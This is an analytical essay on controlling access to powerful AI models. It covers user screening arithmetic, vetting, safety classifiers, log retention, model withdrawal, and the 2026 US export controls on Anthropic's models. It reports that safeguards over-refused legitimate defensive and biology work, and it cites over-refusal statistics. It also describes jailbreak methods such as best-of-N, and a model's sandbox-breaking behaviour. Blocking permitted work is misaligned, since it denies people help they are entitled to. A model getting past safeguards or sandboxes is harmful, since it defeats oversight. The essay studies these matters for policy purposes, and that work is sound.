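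Some defenders would rather have no delay. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, wanted AI help to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on Claude models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

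Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has gone further and said that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, thinks this is overstated. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face has specialists who can set up a model in an emergency, so its experience is a poor guide to what a hospital would do with the same weights. That experience is a good argument for giving trusted defenders a less restricted model before an emergency, which a company can do without publishing anything.

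Governments have so far put most of their effort into closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework, under which officials review certain leading models for cyber risk, does not appear to cover open-weight models. The review therefore applies to models that their owners could still withdraw. AISI and CAISI did examine Kimi K3 before its release, but neither had authority over Moonshot, a Beijing company, which released the weights anyway.

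## Counting users: what screening can find among a billion people

A company that keeps its model weights private can still control who uses the model, but it has to make that decision for far more people than any earlier access control has covered. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 135,000 weekly users for each of the 8,902 people approved to handle select agents. CTV News reported 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, so ChatGPT gained an average of about 1.4 million a day over the next seven months.

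### What a regulator can do for thousands

Most checks in the pathogen regime take someone's time for each person or building. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that after its first inspection, a laboratory needs another every three years to renew its registration. Former inspectors told them that some laboratories never get through the first registration. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program took an average of 19 business days to issue its final report on an inspection. An institution that holds Tier 1 agents must also assess each person's suitability before giving them access and continue to do so afterwards, so colleagues who see the scientist every week are part of the check.

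None of this is possible for a billion people. Interviewing every ChatGPT user for half an hour once every three years would keep about 111,000 interviewers busy full time. Sina reports that 2.5 million businesses use OpenAI's products. Visiting each one once every three years would take more than 800,000 visits a year, while the Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Most ChatGPT users have no site to inspect and no employer who could vouch for how they use it.

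A search of electronic records is different because it is mostly automated. Banks already check the identity of hundreds of millions of customers. But at the Federal Select Agent Program's refusal rate of about one in 235, a check on all of ChatGPT's users would bar about five million people, almost none of them for anything to do with weapons. The program's most common reason for barring people in 2024 was unlawful presence in the United States, in seven of 18 cases. The real total would probably exceed five million, since people with criminal convictions seldom apply to work with anthrax.

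Providers therefore have to rely mostly on how people use the model, and look for the few whose behaviour suggests they mean harm.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

How far a provider can trust such a search depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the feature the search is looking for, here the intent to misuse. Call the base rate π, the share of misusers that a detector catches s, and the share of harmless people that it wrongly flags f. The share of its flags that are right is

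πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If f is much larger than π, nearly all the flags are wrong, even if the detector catches every misuser.

Nobody knows how many people intend serious misuse, such as making a weapon, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 120 of 1.2 billion users do, or one in ten million, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 114 of the 120 and about 1.2 million harmless people, so about 1 flag in 10,500 would be correct.

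If one of 10,000 registered people, roughly the number in the select agent regime, is a misuser, the same detector will wrongly flag about ten others and probably flag the misuser too. About one flag in 12 is correct, and an investigator could look into every case within a few weeks.

The detector's flags are more likely to be right here because the base rate is higher. Having a smaller group only reduces the number of flags. If registered scientists were no more likely than anyone else to be misusers, only one flag in 10,500 would be right for them too. There is some reason to think the rate is higher among people with dangerous material at hand, because the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But one in 10,000 may still be too high an estimate, because the Select Agent Program reports no deaths or illnesses among the public from work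 in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. Either way, ten false alarms are few enough to investigate.

The assumption of 120 misusers matters just as much. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for designing explosive devices. If ChatGPT had 12,000 serious misusers rather than 120, about one flag in 106 would be correct. The detector would do well on common kinds of abuse. If one user in 200 were a spammer, more than four in five flags would be correct. Companies can therefore be good at removing spammers but poor at finding someone who wants to make a virus.

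A better detector would help, but for half the people it flagged to be among the 120 misusers, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in ten million. To be 95% confident that its false-flag rate was this low, a company would have to run the detector on about 32 million people it knew to be harmless and get no false flags.

The 0.1% in the example is also a rate per person, whereas many safeguards check one message at a time. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, someone who sends 50 of them has nearly a 5% chance of being flagged at least once. If all 1.2 billion users did so, about 59 million would be flagged.

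### A second check

Companies can have staff review each flagged account before acting on it. If this review keeps 90% of the misusers and 1% of the harmless people, it leaves about 103 misusers and 12,000 harmless people. About one in 118 of these accounts then belongs to a misuser. The two checks together miss about 17 of the 120 misusers.

This is a large improvement, and the work is affordable if the company screens everybody once a year. Reviewing 1.2 million flags at ten minutes each would take 200,000 hours, a year's work for about 110 reviewers. If the same number of flags arrived every week, the company would need more than 5,000 reviewers. A reviewer who handled 48 flags a day would see a real case about once a year, which would make it hard to stay alert.

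The calculation assumes that the detector and the reviewer make mistakes independently, so that a harmless person flagged by the detector is no more likely than any other to worry the reviewer. This will often be false, because both judge the same questions. A novelist's questions about poisoning, for example, could alarm the reviewer for the same reason they alarmed the detector. If reviewers wrongly upheld 20% of the false flags rather than 1%, about 240,000 harmless people would remain flagged, and only one in 2,340 of the remaining flags would be correct.

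Independence is more plausible if the review uses evidence from outside the conversation, as Wybitul proposed, such as a letter from an employer or proof that an account's owner works at a hospital. But a misuser who really has such a job will also pass this check.

Screening may also miss more of the misusers who matter most. A detector that catches 95% of misusers in a test may catch a much smaller share of those who know about it and choose their words carefully.

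### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes more about its enforcement than OpenAI does. The table gives its figures since Anthropic (2025) first released them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
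| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic (2026) doesn't explain why. The 2026 figures cover breaches of its usage policy, its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude, whereas in August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only the usage policy. The company may therefore be counting more kinds of ban, though it may also have gained many users or become stricter.

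The number of bans is a poor estimate of the number of dangerous people. One spammer can open thousands of accounts, and someone who loses an account can open another. Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason, so a user in an unsupported country counts the same as a thief writing malicious software.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistakes. Anthropic restored 1,700 accounts in the second half of 2025 and 42,000 in the first half of 2026. The 42,000 are only 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but few people appeal. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. That is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, though some wrongly banned people will have moved to another company's model instead of appealing.

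For comparison, the European Commission says online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal procedures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's 11% is lower, which could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them. The comparison is rough because many of the platforms' decisions were about individual posts.

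Some people can't appeal because they don't know that a safeguard has affected them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had promised to inform people when it refuses or downgrades a request on national security grounds. A downgrade means that a weaker model answers. This is much milder than a ban, so a company can tolerate many more false flags if they lead only to downgrades. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. The company then doesn't have to find the misusers, but honest biologists also get worse answers.

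Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The company banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025, so it has published this kind of analysis for very roughly one ban in 2,500.

About two-thirds of the 832 had used the model to prepare an attack, for example by writing malicious software, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures whether the rise was real or Anthropic's investigators had become better at finding serious cases.

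The study also found that some signals a detector might use are weak. Security teams have often judged attackers by the number of techniques they use, but the least skilled people in Anthropic's sample used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model supplied what the novices lacked. Whether someone used a chat window, a coding tool or the API didn't predict risk either. Anthropic found that a better sign was whether a person had built software that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little supervision. Many honest programmers also build software that runs a model unattended, so a detector would have to look at what the program did.

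OpenAI's published figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but not banned accounts or appeals. OpenAI describes other misuse case by case. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), for example, covers a report in which the company said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations.

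European law requires both companies to publish more, but the figures can't be converted into numbers of people. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company classes warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately, even when several result from one piece of content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the law applies to.

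Neither company's main transparency page gives the error rate of its detectors, the number of cases that staff reviewed or the number of users whose identity it checked. Outsiders need these figures for the calculation above, so they can't work out how often a flag is right. A company could publish them as ranges without making its detectors much easier to evade.

### Vetting only the people who want sensitive help

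Developers could avoid vetting a billion people by requiring proof only from those whose work requires dangerous help. Most users want help with an essay or a recipe, and a model can refuse them dangerous help without knowing who they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes for people who need such help for their work, with different admission rules.

The size of this group depends on what counts as sensitive. ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worldwide work in cybersecurity. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in all fields in 2018. If a fifth of them work in the life sciences, which is a guess, that adds 1.8 million. The total of 7.3 million is about 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users and about 820 times the number of people approved to handle select agents.

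A wider group would include the maintainer of the dental clinics' booking system, who is a programmer rather than a security specialist. Sina reports that more than 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming. That figure is a rough upper limit on OpenAI's professional users, though some of them only write reports.

The table applies the same two checks to each group. All of the numbers of misusers are assumptions.

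| Group | People | Misusers among them | Flags from the detector | Flags that are right | Cases that are right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1.2 billion | 120 | 1.2 million | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 118 |
| Users of ChatGPT Work and Codex | 35 million | 120 | 35,100 | 1 in 308 | 1 in 4.4 |
| Security staff and life scientists | 7.3 million | 120 | 7,400 | 1 in 65 | 1 in 1.7 |
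| Security staff and life scientists | 7.3 million | 12 | 7,300 | 1 in 641 | 1 in 8 |
| Scientists who handle dangerous pathogens | 100,000 | 10 | 110 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1.1 |

The reply is largely right about the workload. Even for 7.3 million people, the detector produces a few thousand flags, not over a million, and a modest team could review them properly. How often a flag is right depends on how many misusers apply. If all 120 did, more than half of the cases left after review would be real. If having to apply deterred nine in ten of them, most of the remaining cases would be false, but the deterrence would be a success.

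People who don't apply for vetted access are still among the other 1.19 billion users, and they must get past the model's refusals or use an open-weight model instead. Vetting a small group makes it easier to serve honest specialists but doesn't strengthen the refusals.

Vetted accounts are also worth stealing. If one in 10,000 of the 7.3 million changed hands each year, because the owner sold it, lent it or lost the password, unvetted people would gain access to 730 accounts a year. Checking the owner's credentials wouldn't reveal this, because the owner really is a biologist.

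Providers could reduce the work further by relying on employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a company event in June that drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous material and that "we can piggyback on those protocols". The Select Agent Program similarly approves both institutions and people. If each employer had 200 relevant staff, a provider could cover all 7.3 million people by approving about 36,500 employers. But many people who find software flaws and many volunteers who maintain open-source programs work alone.

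Users are easier to vet in biology than in software. The 100,000 in the table assumes that the rest of the world has ten times as many scientists working with dangerous pathogens as the United States has approved. Most of these scientists belong to an institution that somebody already inspects, and a biology student who can't get detailed help with Ebola loses little. In software, a provider that approved only security specialists would turn away the clinics' maintainer.

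## Observing served models: what the provider can see, change and withdraw

Vetting decides who may use a dangerous thing, but the older access controls have little effect on what happens next. Once a scientist has a culture of plague, the Select Agent Program depends on inspections and on what the laboratory reports. A model served from a company's own computers is easier to control in this respect, because the company receives every request and sends every answer.

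### The tool without the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. A developer lets people use an AI system through a controlled interaction that limits what they can do with the system and keeps them from altering or copying it. A model is both a file that people can read, copy and pass on and a tool that does work, so a company can let people use the tool while keeping the file.

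When Shevlane wrote, people worried about the misuse of AI research mostly argued over which code and models to publish. He thought withholding information works well for facts, such as the number of warheads a country has, because the holder can disclose one fact and keep another secret. He thought it works badly for know-how, because anyone who knows enough to use a technique for good can also use it for harm. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were sometimes offensive. People who downloaded it could not use it unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

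Shevlane's closest example outside AI is a laboratory that makes DNA to order, because it keeps the machine and can check each order. The Select Agent Program has less control, because a laboratory that holds a culture can grow more of it or alter it, with only rules and inspectors to prevent this.

His main example within AI was GPT-3, which OpenAI began serving in 2020. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. Approving uses one at a time suits a service with few customers, but companies with hundreds of millions of users use classifiers for most of these decisions.

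### A decision on every request

A provider can decide whether to allow a use every time someone sends a message, whereas an NIH committee decides once a year whether a researcher may keep using a dataset. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When one of them detects a restricted request, an older model answers instead, and the system tells the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this switch a fallback.

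Sending a flagged question to a weaker model is less restrictive than refusing it, but it withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. Flagged biology questions first went to Opus 4.8 and, by August, to the newer Opus 5. Users with flagged questions get better help whenever the company improves its second-best model, which is safe as long as that model isn't dangerous.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes.

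| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing working attacks, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit such help to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
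| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic put ransomware in the top class because it helps attackers far more than defenders. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk class differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The classifier can't detect either, so it blocks both kinds of request.

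Fable 5 would still respond to the thief and the maintainer of the dental clinics' booking system in the same way. It would help both of them repair a flaw they already knew about, and would often help them find one that other models could find, but it would not write a demonstration of how the flaw works. The maintainer would lose some convenience, and the thief would not get a working attack unless he wrote it himself or got it from another model. This is better than blocking the whole request or answering all of it.

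According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, the newer model may now search for software flaws in general, but its classifiers still redirect requests to write attacks or to scan binaries, which are programs in the form a computer runs, without the readable source code. The rule on binaries favours defenders, since a company that makes commercial software has the source code and an outsider usually doesn't. It doesn't protect the dental clinics, because their booking system is open source and attackers can read its code too.

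Every classifier makes mistakes, but its owner can choose whether it more often blocks harmless requests or allows harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this band of requests a safety margin and says the company made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

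Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make developing them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one widely. Catching them requires a record of what people ask.

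### The log, and going back to it

A laboratory's inventory shows who holds which organism, and its registration describes the work in general terms, but neither records what a scientist did on a given day. A model provider's log can contain the requests and answers word for word.

Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic didn't store their requests. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage, including for customers who reach Claude through other companies' clouds. Individual subscribers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

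Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company wants to look at many requests together. In a best-of-N jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of the same request in the hope that one will work. Each may look like a clumsy question, but the attack is obvious when the requests are seen together. Espionage or extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests.

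Stored requests also let a provider check past use when it learns of a new problem. Suppose a researcher reports that a certain phrasing gets past the biology classifier. The provider can search the requests it has kept from the past 30 days, list the accounts that used that phrasing and read what each received. A laboratory that learned a strain was more dangerous than anyone had thought could look up which scientists had samples, but it would have to ask them what they had done with them.

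The company deletes requests after 30 days unless an automated system flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, which considerably limits what it can observe. Someone who asks twelve questions, one a week, never has more than five in the log at once. American laboratories must keep select agent records for three years. A provider could do the same, but it would then hold three years of users' medical worries, legal drafts and unfinished software, which a thief could steal or a government could demand.

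Anthropic has tried to limit this danger. By default, its staff can't read stored business conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags the content, and a log they can't alter records each access.

### Withdrawing a model and repairing it

When a laboratory loses its registration, somebody has to destroy or move every vial, and when NIH ends a researcher's access to a dataset, the downloaded file is still on the university's server. A provider, however, can end access to a served model everywhere in minutes, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when a government order led it to cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those users could not ask the models anything more, but they kept the answers they already had, which may be all that a person planning an attack needs.

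A provider can also repair a safeguard for all its customers at once, for example by replacing a classifier overnight, and they need not install anything. Nobody can change organisms already in other people's freezers. At the end of June, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding.

Anthropic's revision of the biology classifier that summer went in the other direction. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons: the company believed that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that harmful work in biology often looks like ordinary research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed captopril,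 a common drug for high blood pressure, isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

The classifier works from written rules about what to block and allow, which Anthropic calls its constitution. Over several weeks the company rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. After the August update, Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still passed on questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules.

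The table shows how the safeguards changed over five months. The November figures come from the company's early testing, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| June, at launch | First set of classifiers | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, on all subjects together |
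| End of June | New cyber classifier | The reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases, more false flags in coding |
| August | Rewritten and retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September, Fable 5.1 | More precise cyber classifiers, and searching for flaws allowed | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November, Fable 5.2 | Further revision | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

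If the reductions in biology multiply, of every 100 questions that went to a weaker model at launch, about 15 would still have gone there in August and 9 in November. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives 40 in September and 16 in November. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured different products at different times and because people may have stopped asking questions they expected the system to block.

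Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it said that all biology fallbacks had fallen by that amount, and in September it said that false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions had. The difference matters to professional biologists, for whom little had changed.

A provider can reduce blocks by separating harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately or simply by allowing more requests, so fewer blocks don't necessarily mean a better classifier. Part of the September reduction came from allowing searches for flaws. The company says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. To check this, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests got through before and after each change, which the table doesn't show.

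### One model with several sets of permissions

A provider can serve the same model with different safeguards to different users, whereas nobody can breed a strain of Ebola that grows only for vaccine researchers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. At launch, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the cybersecurity partners in Project Glasswing, with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. A provider can therefore grant permission subject by subject. According to Anthropic, ordinary users of Fable 5 got effectively the same performance as users of Mythos 5 in more than 95% of sessions at launch.

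A provider can also put a strong model inside a product that does only one job. Companies that haven't joined Anthropic's verification programme for security work can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and tracks the repairs. Shevlane described an early version of this approach. A developer could make GPT-3 act only as a mathematics tutor by placing each user's question in a template full of mathematics questions, with a polite refusal after any question on another subject. A determined user could probably have got around the template, and a product built on a dangerous model needs stronger barriers.

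Wybitul's proposed verification scheme requires permission for particular answers instead of for the model. Everyone uses the same model, and while it writes an answer, the system identifies the answer's category of knowledge and checks whether the user has supplied the identity document or certificate required for that category. The system could refuse and tell the user which proof to supply when it is confident that an answer is restricted, and answer but record the exchange more fully when it is unsure.

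Companies could buy identity checks from existing services for a one-time payment of less than two dollars per user. Someone would still have to divide biology into categories. Wybitul suggests starting from existing lists, such as laboratory safety levels, and splitting each dangerous project into the knowledge it requires, such as how to obtain, grow and purify an organism. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

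He considers three ways to build the check:

- A company could train a separate model for each level of permission. This would be very secure, because the restricted knowledge would be absent from the lower levels, but the company might have to maintain dozens of models.
- It could confine each sensitive subject to its own part of a single model and check the user's permission whenever that part became active. A person who found a way to keep the part inactive would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had built this when Wybitul proposed it.
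- It could have a classifier read the answers, as companies already do. This is the most practical, but the classifier is usually smaller than the model it checks, and people can exploit the gap.

Wybitul's best argument is about requests that a model would otherwise refuse. If a company asks for proof only in those cases, nobody is worse off, because a biologist can supply the proof or accept the refusal she would have got anyway. This is right if the proof is hard to fake or borrow. The argument doesn't extend to questions that models currently answer for everybody, where each new requirement makes things harder for honest people. He also concedes that the scheme links real names to questions, which makes surveillance easier and a leak more damaging.

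### How often the safeguards are wrong

Independent measurements of these mistakes are scarce. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports one of the most useful. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions by hand and agreed on how to classify each one. A model should refuse to answer 249 of them for anyone, because the answers could help cause a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research that a verified scientist might need but the general public doesn't. A model should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some are close to dangerous subjects.

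SecureBio put the questions to 52 models from ten developers. On the 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the public, the least cautious model refused fewer than 10% and the most cautious refused almost all. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless questions. The lowest score was 75%, from a model that wrongly refused 36 of the 144. SecureBio found that the models with the highest refusal rates on dangerous questions tended to do worse on harmless ones. The questions they wrongly refused were mostly those closest to dangerous subjects, so clearer rules about that boundary might prevent many of the mistakes. Anthropic tried to clarify the boundary by rewriting its constitution.

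These scores don't carry over directly to everyday use because the harmless questions are deliberately harder to classify than what most people ask. A model that refuses a quarter of them would refuse far fewer in ordinary conversation. For comparison, Wybitul cites a wrong-refusal rate of about 0.5% for an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers on general queries. A perfect score also doesn't rule out wrong refusals, since a model that wrongly refuses 2% of similar questions would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none of the 144.

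Safeguards against dangerous requests probably work less well in practice than the test suggests. SecureBio had yet to test the models against jailbreaks or in languages other than English, and someone who wants to make a weapon is unlikely to ask as plainly as a specialist writing a test.

SecureBio repeated its measurements over about three months and found that the same model could behave differently from one date to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% after Google added a check to its API, while it still answered as many harmless questions as before. In the same period GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 came to refuse fewer dangerous questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

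Google's repair reached every user without making the model less helpful. The declines in the other two models show the drawback of being able to change a model for everyone at once. A company can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can strengthen one, by accident or to please customers, and outsiders may learn of it only if somebody repeats a test. By contrast, the US government has to publish a rule before it removes a pathogen from the select agent list.

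### Customers who refuse the log

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule met resistance as soon as it took effect. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their staff's use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. If a law firm had asked Fable 5 to check a client's contract, another company would have held the contract for a month.

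Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different arrangement, which the company announced in September 2026 after working it out with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. The customer can keep the log in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling period of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on computer attacks or biological weapons, or the use of a stolen password. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

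The customer's staff may be better reviewers than Anthropic's. A bank's security team knows whether the employee who asked for help breaking into a server had permission to test it, which is information the classifier lacked. But a company whose managers are planning an attack would be reviewing its own conduct, and ordinary firms might be slow to act against a valuable employee. If an attacker used stolen accounts at three companies, each company would hold only part of the evidence. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether its systems could combine that evidence.

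CX Today's headline overstates the retreat. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day storage was still the default in November 2026. Eligible customers could use Fable models without storage for a limited time, until the new arrangement was ready, and classifiers still checked their requests as they arrived. To keep these customers, Anthropic gave up the protection that depends on reviewing their past requests. A government inspector who considered a laboratory's records essential would not have to worry about losing a customer.

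### Other companies' computers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own clouds. Anthropic applies the same retention rules there, but when a customer uses Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent, the stored requests stay with Amazon or Google. Searching those requests after a new warning therefore depends on those companies' systems as well as Anthropic's. Withdrawing and restoring access also takes more coordination. When the June suspension ended, Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and said it would restore access through the three clouds as quickly as possible.

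The chain gets longer when a software company builds a product on Claude and sells it to other businesses. Anthropic lets some of these products offer their own customers the temporary exemption from storage. Each extra company in the chain may know its customers better than Anthropic does, but it is another place where a check can fail. The Select Agent Program avoids this problem by registering every institution that keeps a listed organism.

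### Who holds the powers

The controls a provider uses to protect the public can also serve its own interests. Fable 5's distillation classifiers keep dangerous abilities from less careful developers and also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. At launch the model also gave worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. That restriction may well have a safety purpose, but it also affects the company's rivals. Someone turned down by the Select Agent Program can appeal to the government department that runs it and then to a court, whereas a user whose question is sent to a weaker model has little recourse beyond complaining to the company.

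Shevlane expected this objection and answered that private companies need not make the rules. Shops refuse to sell alcohol to children because the law requires it, and a law could similarly decide which abilities an AI company may offer and to whom. He also doubted that publishing models would spread power as widely as people assume, because everyone who downloads a model can use it as they like but gains no say over how others use it. That is a fair reply to people who treat open release as a form of democracy, but it doesn't make a company's private rules any more legitimate in the meantime. Enforcing such a law would also require inspectors with access to the logs and error rates that companies now mostly keep to themselves.

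The provider loses all these powers if the weights are stolen or the developer publishes them. Researchers have looked for ways to keep some control over a model that runs on the user's own computer, and Shevlane lists several from 2018 to 2021. One adds weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but ruin it if anyone tries to adapt the model. Another trains the model to work well only with a secret key, which the developer can give to chosen users. Even if these methods worked, the developer would have no record of what people asked and no way to stop them after a warning. Shevlane calls this approach an uphill struggle and recommends it mainly where a connection to a server is unreliable, as in a self-driving car.

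Some developers publish weights because they can't afford to serve a model. An academic laboratory may be able to train a small biology model but not to run a secure service for it, with accounts, classifiers, and staff to read the classifiers' warnings. Shevlane suggested a shared organization that would host models from many developers and have experts decide, by common standards, who may use which abilities. This would give small laboratories an alternative to open release and take some of the decisions away from companies that profit from the models. It would also put many models behind one organization's security, so a single break-in could release them all.

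## A case in detail: US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

A government can also use a provider's power to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from everyone who was not a citizen or permanent resident of the United States. The order relied on export controls, which governments designed for goods and technical data. National Law Review (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading AI model.

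### Exports that never leave the country

American companies need a licence to send certain dual-use goods, software and technical information abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled items. Whether a company needs a licence usually depends on the item and the destination, and sometimes on the buyer.

The controls also cover the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's home country. If a firm in Ohio shows controlled drawings of a jet engine to a Brazilian engineer on its staff, it has exported them to Brazil. The firm can follow this rule because it knows its employees' citizenship and can look up which drawings are controlled.

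BIS usually adds controls by publishing a rule. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular transaction. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

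At the time, no rule in force named an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued under the Biden administration in January 2025, had added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the control list, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule also covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

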